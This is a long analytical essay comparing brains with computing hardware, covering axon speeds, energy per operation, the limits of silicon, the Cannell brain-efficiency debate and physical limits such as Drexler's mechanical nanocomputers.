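Here g is the axon's own width divided by its width including the sheath, usually about 0.7. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) measured axons from three human brains under an electron microscope. Most samples had an average diameter below 1 micrometre, and single axons ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres. An axon of 0.7 micrometres should conduct at 5.5 m/s, which agrees with the speeds measured in patients, and the thickest one at about 70 m/s. Preparing tissue for the microscope shrinks it, so the true speeds may be higher. Skoven and colleagues found 37% shrinkage in rats, and correcting for this would raise 5.5 m/s to nearly 9 m/s.

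An axon must be about 15 micrometres thick to conduct signals at 120 m/s. Axons this thick exist in the human spinal cord, but Liewald and colleagues found none in the cortical tracts they sampled. Bostrom's figure of 0.113 cubic metres is therefore for a brain wired throughout with nerve fibres as thick as the thickest in the body.

The size and speed advantages of electronics also limit each other. Sandberg pointed out in an essay on giant computers that the faster a system's parts work, the longer its internal delays are relative to its own operations. In 10 milliseconds, a neuron at 200 Hz can fire twice, while a 2 GHz processor completes 20 million cycles. If a signal had to cross the machine and return within two clock cycles, the machine could be only about 10 centimetres wide, smaller than a human head. A computer the size of a dwarf planet could act as a single unit at a human pace,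 but not at ten million times that pace.

### What holds brains back

Brains could have evolved thicker axons, which carry signals faster, but these take up much more space. Doubling an axon's speed requires doubling its width, which quadruples its cross-section. Going from 5.5 to 120 m/s would require nearly 500 times the cross-section. Thick axons with heavy myelin also use much more energy, even when they carry no spikes, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025).

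Wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains, even without faster axons. Liewald and colleagues report that white matter, which consists mostly of axons with myelin, makes up 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. Across species, its volume grows as the 4/3 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses. If that trend continued beyond humans, a brain with ten times as much grey matter as ours would need about 21 times as much white matter. Starting from 40%, white matter's share of the neocortex would rise to nearly 60%.

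Signals would also have further to travel in a larger brain. Most axons are about equally thin in brains of all sizes, and only a few are much thicker in large ones. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of mice, notes that these few don't make up for the longer delay between the two hemispheres, which may be why they specialise in different tasks in large brains. Slow axons may still be useful. Liewald and colleagues suggest that a wide range of delays could have made new mental abilities possible in humans.

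Thinner axons would save space, but they are unreliable. A spike depends on channels in the membrane that open and close partly at random. A thick axon has so many channels that the randomness averages out, while in a thin one a few channels can alter the spike. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, put the lower limit for reliable signalling at a diameter of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. In axons between 0.1 and 0.5 micrometres in diameter, the noise shifts spike timing and sometimes adds or deletes a spike. In their simulations, halving an axon's diameter made the height and width of its spikes about 1.7 times as variable. For axons 0.2 micrometres thick, like many in the cerebellum, this noise alone could explain half the variation in how strongly synapses respond.

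The same problem limits how small a whole cell can be. According to *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, simulated cell compartments less than 5 micrometres wide fired more than 10 times per second without any input, and those under 2 micrometres fired up to 30 times per second. They were also too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their spikes. Human cortical axons, at 0.16 micrometres and up, are already close to the lower limit, so the parts of neurons could not be much smaller.

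Heat and blood supply limit how hard brain tissue can work. By Peter Lennie's energy figures, a brain whose neurons all fired 338 times per second would use nearly 4 kilowatts, if energy use rose in proportion to firing rate. Without better cooling, its temperature would rise by about three-quarters of a degree Celsius every second. Blood carries the heat away, and Bostrom suggests in his book that this cooling might already be close to its limit.

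A brain also has to build itself from a single cell, inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal, and keep working as it grows. The process is slow. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that signal speeds roughly doubled between childhood and adulthood, and that delays kept falling until at least age 30. Engineers, by contrast, can assemble a computer from finished parts and switch it on once complete.

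### Memory and reliability

Bostrom's figure of a billion bits for long-term memory is 125 megabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) estimated it in 1986 from experiments on how quickly people learn and forget. The estimate from the sizes of synapses is 59 to 590 terabytes, about half a million to five million times as much. Landauer estimated how much people can be shown to remember, whereas the larger estimate is of how much their synapses might be able to hold. Bostrom's remark that a cheap smartphone stores more than a brain is true only under Landauer's estimate.

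Working memory is even harder to compare. Bostrom warned against comparing the four or five items a person can hold in mind directly with a computer's memory chips, because one item can be a whole idea. He still expected machines to have larger working memories, which might let them immediately grasp relationships that people can only work through step by step.

The claim about reliability is true of single parts. Synapses often fail to pass on a spike, while a processor with tens of billions of transistors can run for months without a noticeable error. Bostrom inferred that a digital mind could save effort by not needing several elements to represent each bit. But large computers are less reliable than their parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. That is about one interruption for every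 six years of a single chip's running time, but one every three hours for the whole job. Programmers handle these failures by saving copies of their work and restarting, whereas a brain keeps running even though it loses cells throughout life.

### Neurons outside the skull

Bostrom's claim also covers enhanced brains, so the comparison has to include tissue that no animal could grow. The size of the birth canal would not limit neural tissue in a tank. Pumps could bring the tissue more oxygen and remove more heat, and its designers might be able to give its neurons thicker axons.

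Laboratories are still far from this. In 2022 Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that dishes of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons improved at the video game Pong within five minutes. Electrical pulses gave the cells the position of the ball, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. In 2025 the company began selling the CL1, a machine that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. Early in 2026, neurons on the company's hardware played the shooting game Doom better than random play would, but much worse than a skilled person.

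These dishes show that neurons can adapt outside a body, but not that they can exceed a brain's limits on speed, noise or size. The Pong culture had about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a brain, and they fired like any others. Thick tissue is harder to keep alive than a thin layer. Organoids, clumps of lab-grown brain tissue a few millimetres across, usually lack working blood vessels, so the cells in the middle tend to die from lack of oxygen.

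Better engineering could probably remove the limits on blood supply and total size before it increased the speed of signals. Certain shrimp have the fastest known axons, which conduct at about 200 m/s. A brain wired with them could be a metre across and meet Bostrom's 10-millisecond requirement, but its signals would still be a million times slower than those in optical fibre. Engineers could replace the long axons with fibre if electronics converted spikes to light and back, but the neurons in this hybrid would still need milliseconds to respond.

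The limits on signal speed apply to a single mind whose parts have to exchange information quickly. They don't limit the total amount of tissue. A thousand separate tanks of tissue could do a thousand times the work of one, just as a thousand people can.

### From fast parts to fast minds

Bostrom argued that the brain must do many things at once because its neurons are too slow for long chains of steps. If a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds to collect its inputs and fire, the brain can perform only about 100 steps in sequence each second. Computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had made this argument in 1982. Some strongly connected human neurons pass on a spike in under 3 milliseconds, so the true limit might be a few hundred steps. Either way, a person who recognises a face in half a second can't be using a long sequential program.

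A neuron can do more work per spike than a circuit does per clock tick, so a 2 GHz clock doesn't mean a computer could think ten million times faster than a person. Before it fires, a neuron may combine inputs from thousands of synapses, while in one tick a circuit completes a small step such as part of a multiplication. A processor also has to do the work of many neurons in turn. In a brain simulation that Frye and colleagues ran in 2007, the processors ticked 700 million times per second, 3.5 million times the peak speed Bostrom gives for neurons. The simulation still ran ten times slower than real tissue, because each processor had to handle about 2,000 neurons and 12 million synapses.

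Clock speeds have also barely risen since the mid-2000s, because faster switching gives off more heat than designers can easily remove. Desktop processors reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest could briefly reach about 6. Nearly all of the growth in computing power since then has come from doing more operations at once. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explained why this may not make a mind faster. By a rule called Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can be divided among n processors, then

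speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

If 99% of a program can be split among processors, a thousand processors make it 91 times faster, but a million make it only 100 times faster. The remaining 1% has to run in sequence and soon takes nearly all the time. Sotala suggested that extra processors might still let a mind follow more trains of thought at once, or take more into account in each decision.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together would be only a little faster than one.

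Language models allow a more direct comparison. A typical model passes each token through its layers in order and can't start the next token until it has finished the last. A model with 100 layers that produces 100 tokens per second therefore completes 10^4 sequential layer steps per second, about 100 times the brain's limit of roughly 100 neural steps per second. An H100 chip runs nearly 200,000 clock cycles during each layer step and spends much of that time waiting for data.

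This hundredfold lead is a rough figure. A layer contains about half a dozen calculations that depend on one another, and counting them separately would raise the lead to about 600-fold. Some specialised chips produce more than 1,000 tokens per second with certain models, which would raise it another tenfold. But 100 tokens per second is only about 20 times as fast as people read, and nobody knows how many layer steps are equivalent to one neural step. By any of these measures, the present lead is far below ten million.

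Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of objection in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare transistors that switch a billion times per second with neurons that fire a hundred times per second, which again gives a ratio of ten million. They then suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and that they must switch 1,000 times in sequence to reproduce the effect of a single spike. The machine would still be 10,000 times faster than a brain, and could do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

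The allowance of 1,000 steps covers only passing on a spike. Deciding whether to fire takes further steps, and according to the supplement, scientists don't agree on how many transistors that would need. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if the decision required well over 1,000 switches in sequence, since biology tends to do things in parallel. Even if it took 100,000 switches in sequence, the machine would be 100 times faster than a brain.

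The argument is strongest as a claim about what is physically possible, because it assumes that every neuron has its own circuit. Existing computers use each circuit to simulate many neurons and keep most of the data in separate memory. Even a machine the size of a large building could keep its signal delays in proportion to the brain's. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, a 25-millisecond delay between distant regions would shrink to 2.5 microseconds, and a signal in optical fibre travels about 500 metres in that time.

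Existing machines have enough arithmetic capacity to do a brain's work 10,000 times faster, but not enough communication capacity. If one brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, doing it 10,000 times faster takes 10^19 FLOP/s, and the Colossus 2 data centre has a peak of 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But software that sent as many messages as the brain does would also need 10,000 times the brain's traversed edges per second, which is about 440 to 16,000 times what the record-holding machine achieved in November 2025.

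## Energy per operation and the limits of silicon chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. LineShine, the fastest ranked supercomputer, draws 42.2 megawatts, as much as 2.1 million brains. Because a watt is one joule per second, dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule, which can be used to compare the efficiency of the two. This comparison bears on Bostrom's claim about ultimate limits, because if neurons already perform nearly as much computation per joule as any machine could, better hardware can outperform the brain only by using more energy.

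The brain's high energy demand created evolutionary pressure for efficiency. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and close to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025).

### Operations per joule

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP per joule for LineShine and 7.3 × 10^10 for KAIROS, a small French machine that led the June 2026 efficiency ranking. Efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines of the same design get bigger, so small machines have an advantage in that ranking.

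AI chips do far better because they work with shorter numbers. The last three columns show how many times more efficient the brain is, for each estimate of its FLOP/s:

| System | FLOP per joule | Brain at 10^13 | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, 64-bit | 5.2 × 10^10 | 10 | 960 | 96,000 |
| JUPITER Booster (15.79 megawatts), 64-bit | 6.3 × 10^10 | 8 | 790 | 79,000 |
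| Colossus 2, whole site, 8-bit | 2.3 × 10^12 | 1/5 | 21 | 2,100 |
| H100 chip, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1/6 | 18 | 1,800 |
| Blackwell Ultra chip, 4-bit | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1/21 | 5 | 470 |

The figures for the AI hardware are theoretical peaks. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400.

The brain is somewhere between about 10 and about 100,000 times as energy-efficient as supercomputers. The 8-bit rows are a fairer comparison because Carlsmith's estimates are for 8-bit arithmetic. In those rows, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chips in the central case, but the chips are already more efficient if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's work.

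The brain's energy advantage is larger for work that moves a lot of data. On HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory speed, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s. If it draws its usual power during the test, that is 5.2 × 10^8 FLOP per joule, and the central estimate of the brain's advantage rises to a factor of nearly 100,000.

Comparing the energy that a brain and a chip use for the same job avoids guessing the brain's FLOP/s. The language model DeepSeek-V3 needs about 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second. That takes 1.3 watts at the H100's peak efficiency and 13 watts at a tenth of the peak. The brain of a person, who writes much more slowly, uses 20 watts. The chip figures leave out cooling and other equipment, and they assume that many users share the chips, so that the model's parameters are read once for all of them. The person can also do things that the model can't. But for this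 job, silicon doesn't seem to be thousands of times less efficient than a brain.

### Where the energy goes

Brains and chips both spend much of their energy moving information. William Levy and Victoria Calvert drew up an energy budget for the human cortex in 2021. They separated computation from communication, in which they included spikes and the release of neurotransmitter. By their division, the cortex spends 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on long-distance communication, 35 times as much. An earlier version of their paper put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20.

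The ratio of the brain's energy per operation to a chip's depends on which energy uses are counted. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) attributes most of the cortex's energy use to synapses, often 90% or more, but synapses both receive signals and process them, so this share includes communication as well as computation. The whole energy budget is the safer figure to compare with chips, because a chip's power rating also covers communication.

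The 2012 paper also allows an estimate of the energy a synapse uses per spike. A synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second. At about 25 kT per molecule, that is 17 to 30 femtojoules per second (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). A synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second therefore uses about 17 to 300 femtojoules per spike, including its upkeep between spikes.

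Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical costs for modern chips:

- switching one logic gate: 0.1 to 100 femtojoules
- one 16-bit FLOP: about 150
- sending one bit across a chip: 600
- sending one bit to another chip: 1,000 to 10,000
- reading one bit from main memory: about 5,000

Reading an 8-bit weight from main memory takes about 40,000 femtojoules, over a hundred times what a synapse uses to handle a spike. A synapse doesn't have to fetch its weight because it stores the weight where it uses it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 million for fetching them from memory, which is 65,000 times as much.

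Wires have become the larger problem as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire holds about as much charge as it did twenty years ago, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite one measurement in which wires already accounted for about half of switching energy in 2004. An H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit FLOP, and only about a fifth of that is needed for the arithmetic.

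Programmers reduce the energy per operation by using each number many times once it has reached the processor. With language models, they do this by processing many users' requests together, so that each weight loaded from memory is used for many requests. A brain can't do this because each synapse serves only one person.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips keep weights close to the circuits that use them, and many do work only when a spike arrives. Intel's Loihi 2, from 2021, can hold a million simulated neurons. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a machine called Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel says the machine can process 380 trillion synaptic operations per second on at most 2,600 watts, or about 1.5 × 10^11 operations per joule.

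Hala Point's synaptic operations can be compared directly with the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, without deciding how many FLOP a spike is worth. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it handles 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^13 of these spikes per joule, 3 to 340 times as many as Hala Point.

Hala Point has far fewer synapses than a brain, but it can update each one about 3,000 times per second, while a synapse in the brain receives a spike once every one to ten seconds. Storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 780 to 7,800 such machines, which could draw 2 to 20 megawatts and would be much faster than necessary.

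Other designs copy different features of the brain. SpiNNaker2, from Dresden, has 152 small general-purpose processors on each chip. They can run any neuron model and slow down to save power when there is little to do. IBM's NorthPole (2023) does not use spikes but spreads all its memory among its processing cores. IBM reported that NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology, which suggests that much of the saving comes from keeping memory close to the processing cores. However, NorthPole's memory is far too small for a large language model.

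These chips are all digital. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that analogue hardware could save much more energy. A voltage can represent a unit's activity, and how easily a connection carries current can represent its weight. The current through the connection is then the product of the two, without the switching that a digital multiplier needs.

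No two analogue circuits behave exactly alike. Training can adapt the weights to one circuit's quirks, but those weights won't work properly in another. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*, because what the system has learned is lost when its hardware fails. A second device can learn to imitate the first one's answers, but this conveys much less information than copying the weights. Thousands of copies of a digital model, by contrast, can learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights.

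If Hinton is right, the brain is energy-efficient partly because it gives up the ability to make exact copies of what it has learned. Digital minds keep that ability, so a company that wants a million identical workers may prefer them despite the extra cost of electricity.

### How much further silicon can go

Computers did twice as much arithmetic per joule every year and a half from 1946 to 2000, and since then the doubling time has been about 2.7 years. Ho and colleagues tried to work out where this trend must end for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all chips. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires:

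energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy of one switch, N is the number of switches per FLOP, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the voltage. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic and chose a range for each quantity:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
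| Switches per FLOP (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire (C) | 2 × 10^-11 farads per metre | 2 × 10^-10 (as today) |
| Wire per switch (L) | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The lowest energy per switch is about ten times the Landauer limit, because a transistor with a smaller energy barrier would make too many errors. The number of switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each step. The worst case allows for circuits that control the calculation, since the H100 seems to use about ten times as many transistors as its multipliers need. Transistors could in theory run on as little as 0.036 volts, but they would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues thought correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings.

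They drew values at random from these ranges and calculated the total many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. The work needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their bit length, so this result is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that level about 21 years after the H100, or around 2043.

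Recent progress at fixed precision has been slower than that. By Nvidia's ratings, Blackwell Ultra does less than a third more 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the H100, which came out about three years earlier. Most of Blackwell Ultra's advantage in AI work comes from using 4-bit numbers, and designers can't keep shortening numbers for much longer.

At 8 bits, the limit works out to about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. How that compares with the brain depends on which estimate of the brain one uses:

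- If the brain's work takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the best silicon would be about 2,400 times as efficient.
- If it takes 10^15, the best silicon would be 24 times as efficient.
- If it takes 10^17, the brain would be about four times as efficient as the best silicon.

The estimate may be too optimistic about silicon, because Ho and colleagues treated the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical and left out most of the energy needed to fetch data from memory. But it is a limit on only one family of machines, and it excludes several ways of doing better, including optical links, analogue circuits, memory that does its own calculations, and reversible computing.

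### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the strongest argument that hardware can do little better than the brain on the same power. Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the practical limits of efficiency, against the view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that it wastes about a million times more energy than it has to. If that view were right, computers that matched the brain could still improve by a factor of a million.

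A bit that uses only the Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, is almost as likely to be wrong as right. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1%, and a computer that has to switch quickly and almost never fail needs about 1 electronvolt per bit.

Cannell then applied the same reasoning to wires. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along by copying it. If each tile uses one bit's worth of energy, carrying a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, or 10 femtojoules with low voltages and elaborate error correction. Real wires on chips fall in this range. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, and if they carry an average of 10 bits per second, signalling needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell concluded that the brain's wiring is within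 about a factor of ten of the limit.

Cannell treated each spike at a synapse as an analogue multiplication, with 8-bit precision at the larger synapses. An analogue device represents a quantity by a number of particles, such as ions, and random variation makes the count imprecise. Each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many particles, so 8 bits requires around 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, all the brain's synapses together need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell assumed the brain uses 10 watts in total, which leaves room for only about a tenfold improvement.

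By the same analysis, chips use 10 to 100 times as much energy per operation as their own lower limit. They also have to move weights over long distances. Cannell calculated that moving 10^15 bits three centimetres, from memory to processor, takes about 3,000 joules. Doing that 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps its weights in place and sends only the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer.

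Cannell also used this to explain why the brain is slow. With a fixed supply of energy, a designer can have a small memory that works quickly or a huge one that works slowly, and he thought the second was better for learning. A brain-like machine that ran a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and one a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. In a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), he summed up his claim by saying that a practical 10-watt computer could improve on the brain in one respect only by being noticeably worse in another.

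### The replies of 2023

The prize drew more than a hundred comments, many from people with training in physics or electronics. Several disputed the first step. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, pointed out that a bit can use a large energy barrier without wasting that energy, because a machine can in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Only the Landauer minimum has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell answered that neither ordinary chips nor brains recover any of the energy. He seems to be right about ordinary chips, since Ho and colleagues also allowed 10 to several hundred times the Landauer limit for each switch.

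The model of wires is weaker. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it a given distance. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected to modelling a wire as a row of tiles. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. No part of the wire copies a bit from the part before, so the argument from erasure doesn't apply.

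*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints a counterexample from a participant called spxtr. One 100-metre coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts of a 1-watt signal as heat. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, it could carry about 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the heat loss by the bit rate and the cable's length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below Cannell's lower figure.

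The coaxial cable example refutes the supposed law of physics, but it doesn't show that chips can do as well, because such a cable is far too thick to use inside one. The ordinary formula for wires on chips gives about 200 femtojoules to charge and discharge a millimetre of today's wire at 1 volt, which explains why Cannell's figure matched real chips. But the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 0.1 volts it is 2 femtojoules. Reducing the capacitance to the lowest value that Ho and colleagues considered possible would bring it down to 0.2. Their best case for silicon therefore has wires that use a fiftieth of the energy in Cannell's lower figure.

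Cannell and DaemonicSigil also disagreed about alternatives to ordinary wires. Cannell's essay acknowledged that light can carry a bit a long way with little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a wire, which makes optical parts too bulky for the dense wiring inside a chip. He considered superconducting wires even less practical. DaemonicSigil replied that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that future engineers might find some third way. Cannell's objection to optical links is strongest for the shortest wires. Such links could still help with signals between chips, which are among the most energy-intensive operations in the list above.

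Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This matters for Bostrom's claim, which is about the best hardware anyone could ever build.

The assumed operation count is harder to settle. One participant in the prize discussion asked how the brain could be near a limit when a single spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and lets in thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back. Cannell replied that besides passing on a bit, a synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies, and updates the weight, and that an analogue device needs many particles to do this accurately. He agreed that a synapse would be extremely wasteful if it did only the work of a single logic gate.

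DaemonicSigil replied that the multiplication does not have to be analogue. The two inputs to an 8-bit multiplication hold 16 bits in total, so the Landauer limit puts its minimum energy at about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell allowed. Reaching that minimum would take a nearly reversible circuit, so this figure again applies to ideal machines, not existing ones. Another participant argued that Cannell had confused the computation needed to imitate a synapse with the useful computation it does. Cannell's result might show that nobody can simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts, but thinking might not require all those multiplications.

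The evidence on synapses partly supports the critics. In simple models, each spike needs only an addition. Synapses also seem to store roughly 5 bits, and under Cannell's own rule a 5-bit operation needs only about 1/64 as many particles as an 8-bit one. He acknowledged that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argued that the few precise ones would dominate the total.

The contest's organiser, who had given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and called the tile model probably invalid. The critics Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil each won $150. The organiser judged the entries as a self-described layman, so the prizes are weaker evidence than the calculations.

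Erdil also published the CMOS estimate with two colleagues later that year, and the two sides' estimates for conventional chips are fairly close. Cannell put the energy use of 2021 GPUs at 10 to 100 times above their limit, and Ho and colleagues put the H100 about 200 times above it. Their estimates of the brain make more difference. In the prize discussion, Cannell used 10^14 synaptic operations per second, or 10^13 per joule at 10 watts. The CMOS limit is about 120 times higher if each synaptic operation is worth one 8-bit FLOP. For the brain to be near the limit, either a synapse must perform the equivalent of many FLOP per spike, or the energy needed for memory must cancel most of silicon's advantage. Either is possible, but the physics of wires doesn't establish either one.

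### Power and total performance

A machine can be less efficient than a brain and still do far more, because it can use more power. Byrnes said that, for this reason, the question of efficiency hardly mattered to him. A machine that matched a person while using a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries.

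Cannell largely agreed, but noted two exceptions. Efficiency matters a great deal for robots, because they have to carry their own power supply. And the world's power generation, which he put at less than 5 terawatts, would support at most 250 million such machines at 20 kilowatts each. In 2023 the supply of chips was a much tighter constraint than power. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 then cost only about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips become much cheaper and energy doesn't, electricity will make up more of the cost of computing, and the limit on operations per joule will also limit how cheap computing can get.

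The Colossus 2 data centre can draw as much power as 62 million human brains, and it does as much arithmetic as 2.9 million of them if each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. It uses more energy per operation than a brain, but it can do far more arithmetic in total because it can draw over a gigawatt, which no brain can.

Living tissue could also use more power if someone grew enough of it. A gigawatt would support 50 million brains' worth of neurons. If it instead powered chips at the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, those chips could match the computation of 1.2 billion brains if each brain requires 10^15 FLOP/s, but only 12 million if each requires 10^17. At equal power, ordinary silicon would therefore do far more computation than tissue only if matching a brain takes about 10^15 FLOP/s or less. If it takes much more, a large advantage per joule would have to come from hardware that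 Ho and colleagues left out.

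## Limits on computation set by physics

Bostrom's claim about the ultimate limits of hardware covers every possible kind of computer, not only those made of silicon transistors. Estimates for other kinds come from engineers' paper designs and from physicists' calculations of the most any machine could do. They range from about 10^21 operations per second for a device the size of a sugar cube to 5 × 10^50 for a kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy. The largest figures are the least useful for comparing hardware with brains, because those limits apply to brains too.

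### Drexler's mechanical computers

Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and his book *Nanosystems* (1992) describe designs for computers with moving parts a few atoms wide. Rods about a nanometre thick slide inside a solid housing, and a rod's position represents a 0 or a 1. Each rod carries knobs, and a rod can't slide when a crossing rod blocks one of its knobs. This blocking makes a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates.

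*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives figures for Drexler's standard processor, which has a million of these interlocks and 10,000 registers (one-bit memories) in a cube 400 nanometres wide. The processor weighs 10^-16 kilograms, uses 60 billionths of a watt and executes about 10^9 instructions per second. That is 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, about 6,000 times the H100's rating for 8-bit operations, if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

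Each interlock loses only 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, about 1/220 of the Landauer limit at room temperature. The loss can be this small because a rod that slides out and back erases nothing, and a flywheel stores the energy between movements. The registers do erase bits, and if all 10,000 reset in every cycle, the minimum loss set by the Landauer limit accounts for about half of the processor's 60 billionths of a watt.

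Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, cites Drexler for a system the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply, that would execute 10^21 instructions per second. Freitas's figures support this, since the trillion processors it would need would together weigh a tenth of a gram and fill about a fifteenth of a cubic centimetre. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the system would match a million brains.

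Omitting the cooling is a serious flaw, because a trillion processors would give off 60 kilowatts of heat. Water that warmed by 50 degrees would have to flow through the cube at about 0.3 litres per second to carry it away. Drexler's design moves coolant through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound.

Nobody has built such a processor, and its low friction has only been calculated. If a real machine used a thousand times the estimated energy, it would be only about six times as efficient as an H100. Moving parts are also slow. Freitas expected electronics of the same size to switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, because electrons are far lighter than atoms. But mechanical parts are easier to model, so they are useful for showing what is possible, even if other designs could perform better.

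### A computer with the mass of a planet

Bostrom's paper also gives a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. The figure comes from *Matrioshka Brains*, a 1999 manuscript by Robert Bradbury about computers built as nested shells around a star.

Power limits computation much more tightly than mass does. At Drexler's 10^25 instructions per second per kilogram, a computer as heavy as Jupiter could in principle perform 2 × 10^52 instructions per second. But at 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, even 10^42 instructions per second would take 6 × 10^25 watts, about a sixth of the Sun's output.

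A solid planet could not get rid of that much heat, because even one as large as Jupiter would need a surface at about 11,000 kelvin, twice as hot as the Sun's. At a more practical 1,000 kelvin, a planet of that size could radiate the heat from about 6 × 10^37 instructions per second. Reaching 10^42 at room temperature would require spreading the material over a shell about 200 million kilometres wide, which a signal would take 11 minutes to cross. A rate of 10^42 is therefore plausible for a planet's mass of hardware spread around a star, but not for a compact planet of Drexler's processors.

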